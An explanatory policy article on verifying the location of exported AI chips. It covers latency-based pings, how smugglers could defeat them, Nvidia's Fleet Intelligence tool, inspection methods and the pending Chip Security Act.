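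Internet addresses are easier to check than network delay but are weaker evidence of a chip's location. On 22 October 2026, the security firm Lava reported 32 Nvidia B300 GPUs at addresses that location databases assign to China. It found them through monitoring software that their operators had left open to the internet. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), Lava cautioned that a proxy could route traffic through China while the hardware was elsewhere, and that the finding didn't establish a violation. A quick signed reply to a server far from China could have shown that those chips were outside the country, but a slow reply would have been inconclusive.

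### When the signing key is somewhere else

Suppose a smuggler in Kuala Lumpur extracts a GPU's key, copies it to an ordinary computer there and ships the GPU to Shenzhen. The computer signs every nonce promptly, and all the distance limits are correct, but they limit where the computer can be, not where the GPU can be.

If the key stays inside the GPU, this trick fails. The computer in Kuala Lumpur would have to forward each nonce about 2,500 km to Shenzhen and wait for the answer, which adds at least 25 ms.

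Tee and Happel therefore propose identifying the GPU by its hardware fingerprint instead of a key. But their fingerprinting program takes about 2.9 seconds, and the verifier has to detect an added network delay of a few hundredths of a second. If the host ran the GPU 1% faster, it would save about 29 ms, more than enough to hide the extra trip to Shenzhen. The verifier would need a much shorter program or a reliable way to check the clock speed.

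Extracting a key from every registered chip may still be too much trouble for many smugglers. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an imperfect system would help by giving investigators an early warning. That is good enough for export control, which aims to catch more smuggling than today, but not for an agreement between rival states, because a state could muster the resources to extract the keys.

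A smuggler can also keep the chip off the internet. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that delay checks reveal little about chips in shipping or storage, and smugglers usually divert chips in transit. The only sign may be that a chip never checks in. To notice this, the verifier needs a register of every chip sold and a deadline for its first reply. If 10,000 chips leave for Malaysia and only 9,000 reply within two months, the other 1,000 could be in a warehouse, waiting for repair or in China, and someone has to go and look to find out.

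### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia built a location tool before any law required one. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (9 December 2025) reported that the company had demonstrated the tool privately in the preceding months and that customers could choose whether to install it. According to TRT World, it would use the GPU's confidential-computing functions and estimate the chip's location from the delay in communicating with servers that Nvidia runs. Nvidia planned to start with Blackwell chips and was looking into support for the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

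Nvidia introduced the tool that month, under the name Fleet Intelligence, mainly as a way for customers to monitor their chips across several data centres. Infobae reports that the company confirmed the tool could show which country a chip was in, but didn't say whether it would help against smuggling.

The software collects each GPU's power use, temperature, hardware state and configuration, and the network delay. It signs the data with a certificate built into the chip and sends it to Nvidia's servers, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026). A location check needs only the delay and the signature.

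On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence. The tool will verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

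Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties or enforcement procedure, as TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes. Nvidia could presumably refuse to sell more chips to a neocloud that didn't comply. That would matter to a company that wants to stay in business, but not to a shell company that plans to disappear after one shipment. As announced, the requirement also leaves out foreign companies that buy chips only for their own use.

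### Who has to trust whom

In Fleet Intelligence, the vendor makes the chip, holds the root key, runs the timing servers and receives the data, whereas a treaty system would divide these roles differently.

| Party | What it has to trust |
|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Nvidia's keys, firmware and servers, and its willingness to report bad results about its own customers |
| Nvidia | That customers haven't extracted keys or moved chips that no longer connect |
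| Foreign customer | That the software sends only what Nvidia says it does, and that no update will add a way to disable the chips |
| Customer's government | That US law won't require Nvidia to add such a function |

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answered questions from House members behind closed doors on 1 December, and the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, did so the next day. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that lawmakers left Teter's session doubting how rigorously Nvidia had complied with US law. Representative Brian Mast, a Republican, said Nvidia's controls probably resembled those of a maker of video game chips.

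On 3 December, Huang admitted in public testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In 2025, he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. He maintained at the hearing that Nvidia had complied with export controls. The committee has also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, to use if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

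In October, an Nvidia spokesperson called smuggling "a nonfactor" and said the diversion found in recent court cases amounted to less than half of one percent. Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators have detected, so this figure doesn't contradict the estimate of 450,000 chips. If Nvidia considers smuggling insignificant, it has little reason to search hard for it.

BIS could reduce its dependence on Nvidia by running its own landmark servers and checking the chips' signatures itself. It would still have to trust Nvidia's keys and firmware, but Nvidia could no longer withhold or misread a result.

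### Backdoors and the buyers' side

China's top cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as backdoors giving the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denies this. In 2025, it said its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches and explained why it considers both a bad idea.

A location check needs neither. The server confirms that a certain key is within a certain distance, and it doesn't have to see the chip's data. The 2025 text of the Chip Security Act, the bill that would require location checks, also addressed the worry. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the law as requiring a kill switch or a geofence (a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area).

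The regulator's question is still reasonable because a buyer can't easily verify Nvidia's denial. Fleet Intelligence sends power readings, which can reveal something about the work a chip is doing. A rigged chip could also hide data in its replies, as described earlier, unless the signature scheme allows only one valid signature per message.

Nvidia also worries that if foreign buyers distrust tracked chips, some may turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, whose chips Transformer described in 2025 as far behind in quality and scale.

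### Inspections, sworn declarations and cost

In September 2026, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a comparison of ways to locate exported chips. They considered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, network connections or pings. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and judged that only physical inspections and pings currently qualify.

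The law might also accept sworn declarations, Infobae reports, in which a company states under oath where its chips are.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ping | The chip's key is within a certain distance now | Extracted keys and chips that never connect |
| Physical inspection | The chips were on the site that day | Cost, and hosts that know the date in advance |
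| Video inspection | What the camera appeared to show | The host can stage the scene or fake it with AI |
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | A precise position | Signals don't get through a data centre's walls, and attackers can fake them |
| Sworn declaration | A named company accepted legal responsibility | No physical evidence |

A declaration costs almost nothing and makes a false statement easier to punish. It works best on established companies with assets and executives that a court can reach. A shell company can sign one and then disappear, so declarations are weakest where smuggling is most likely.

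Physical inspection is the only method in the table that can find a chip whose key is elsewhere, and inspecting a random sample is enough to expose large-scale substitution. Most of the expense comes from sending inspectors to the site, and BIS has few people for this. Rehman (2026) adds in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspectors must arrive at random times or with very little notice, as in nuclear inspections, because a host could otherwise move chips before the inspection.

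CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. This strongly supports using pings as the first check, though the simulation can't show how many smugglers would extract keys if pings became routine. CSET recommends a ping system with a small number of physical inspections. That combination makes sense because inspectors can use the pings to choose which sites to visit and can find cheating that pings miss.

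### The Chip Security Act

As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law, but its chances of becoming law have improved greatly. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced a House version on 15 May. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text in March 2026.

Congressional leaders now plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The same people say Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, shortly before Huang's hearing. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it hasn't released the final text of this one, and neither chamber has voted on it. The version the House passed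 earlier had no comparable chip limits, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

The 2025 version of the Act gave the industry 180 days to comply. Under the March 2026 text, which Rehman quotes, the Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism must make it possible, as far as practicable, to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits would count. Commerce would choose among these, so the Act could take effect without any pings. Eastland's sources say the bill has changed little since.

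According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the 2025 bill would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. If the final text keeps this requirement, Nvidia could have to explain why a chip stops responding or responds too slowly.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply. Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account.

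Nvidia's announcement of 30 November weakens the association's claim, since the company now requires customers to use the kind of tool the association called untested. The association would have a stronger case if the law demanded a system that a determined state couldn't defeat, because nobody has demonstrated one. But the wording "as far as practicable" in the March text seems to allow a weaker system.

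A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving a US company or an intermediary with ties to China. A Commerce rule in effect since 19 November covers part of this gap by requiring a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders also plan to attach to the defence bill, would further limit such remote access and block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

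Even a perfect location check would not stop a smuggled chip from running. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate, and each would have to verify its licence before connecting. In an earlier version of the plan, reported by Reuters, chips without a proper licence would not start up. That version would also work against smugglers who keep chips offline, if the licence had to be renewed regularly and smugglers could not break the chip's own lock. But it would require the kind of remote control over a buyer's hardware that Nvidia says its chips do not contain.
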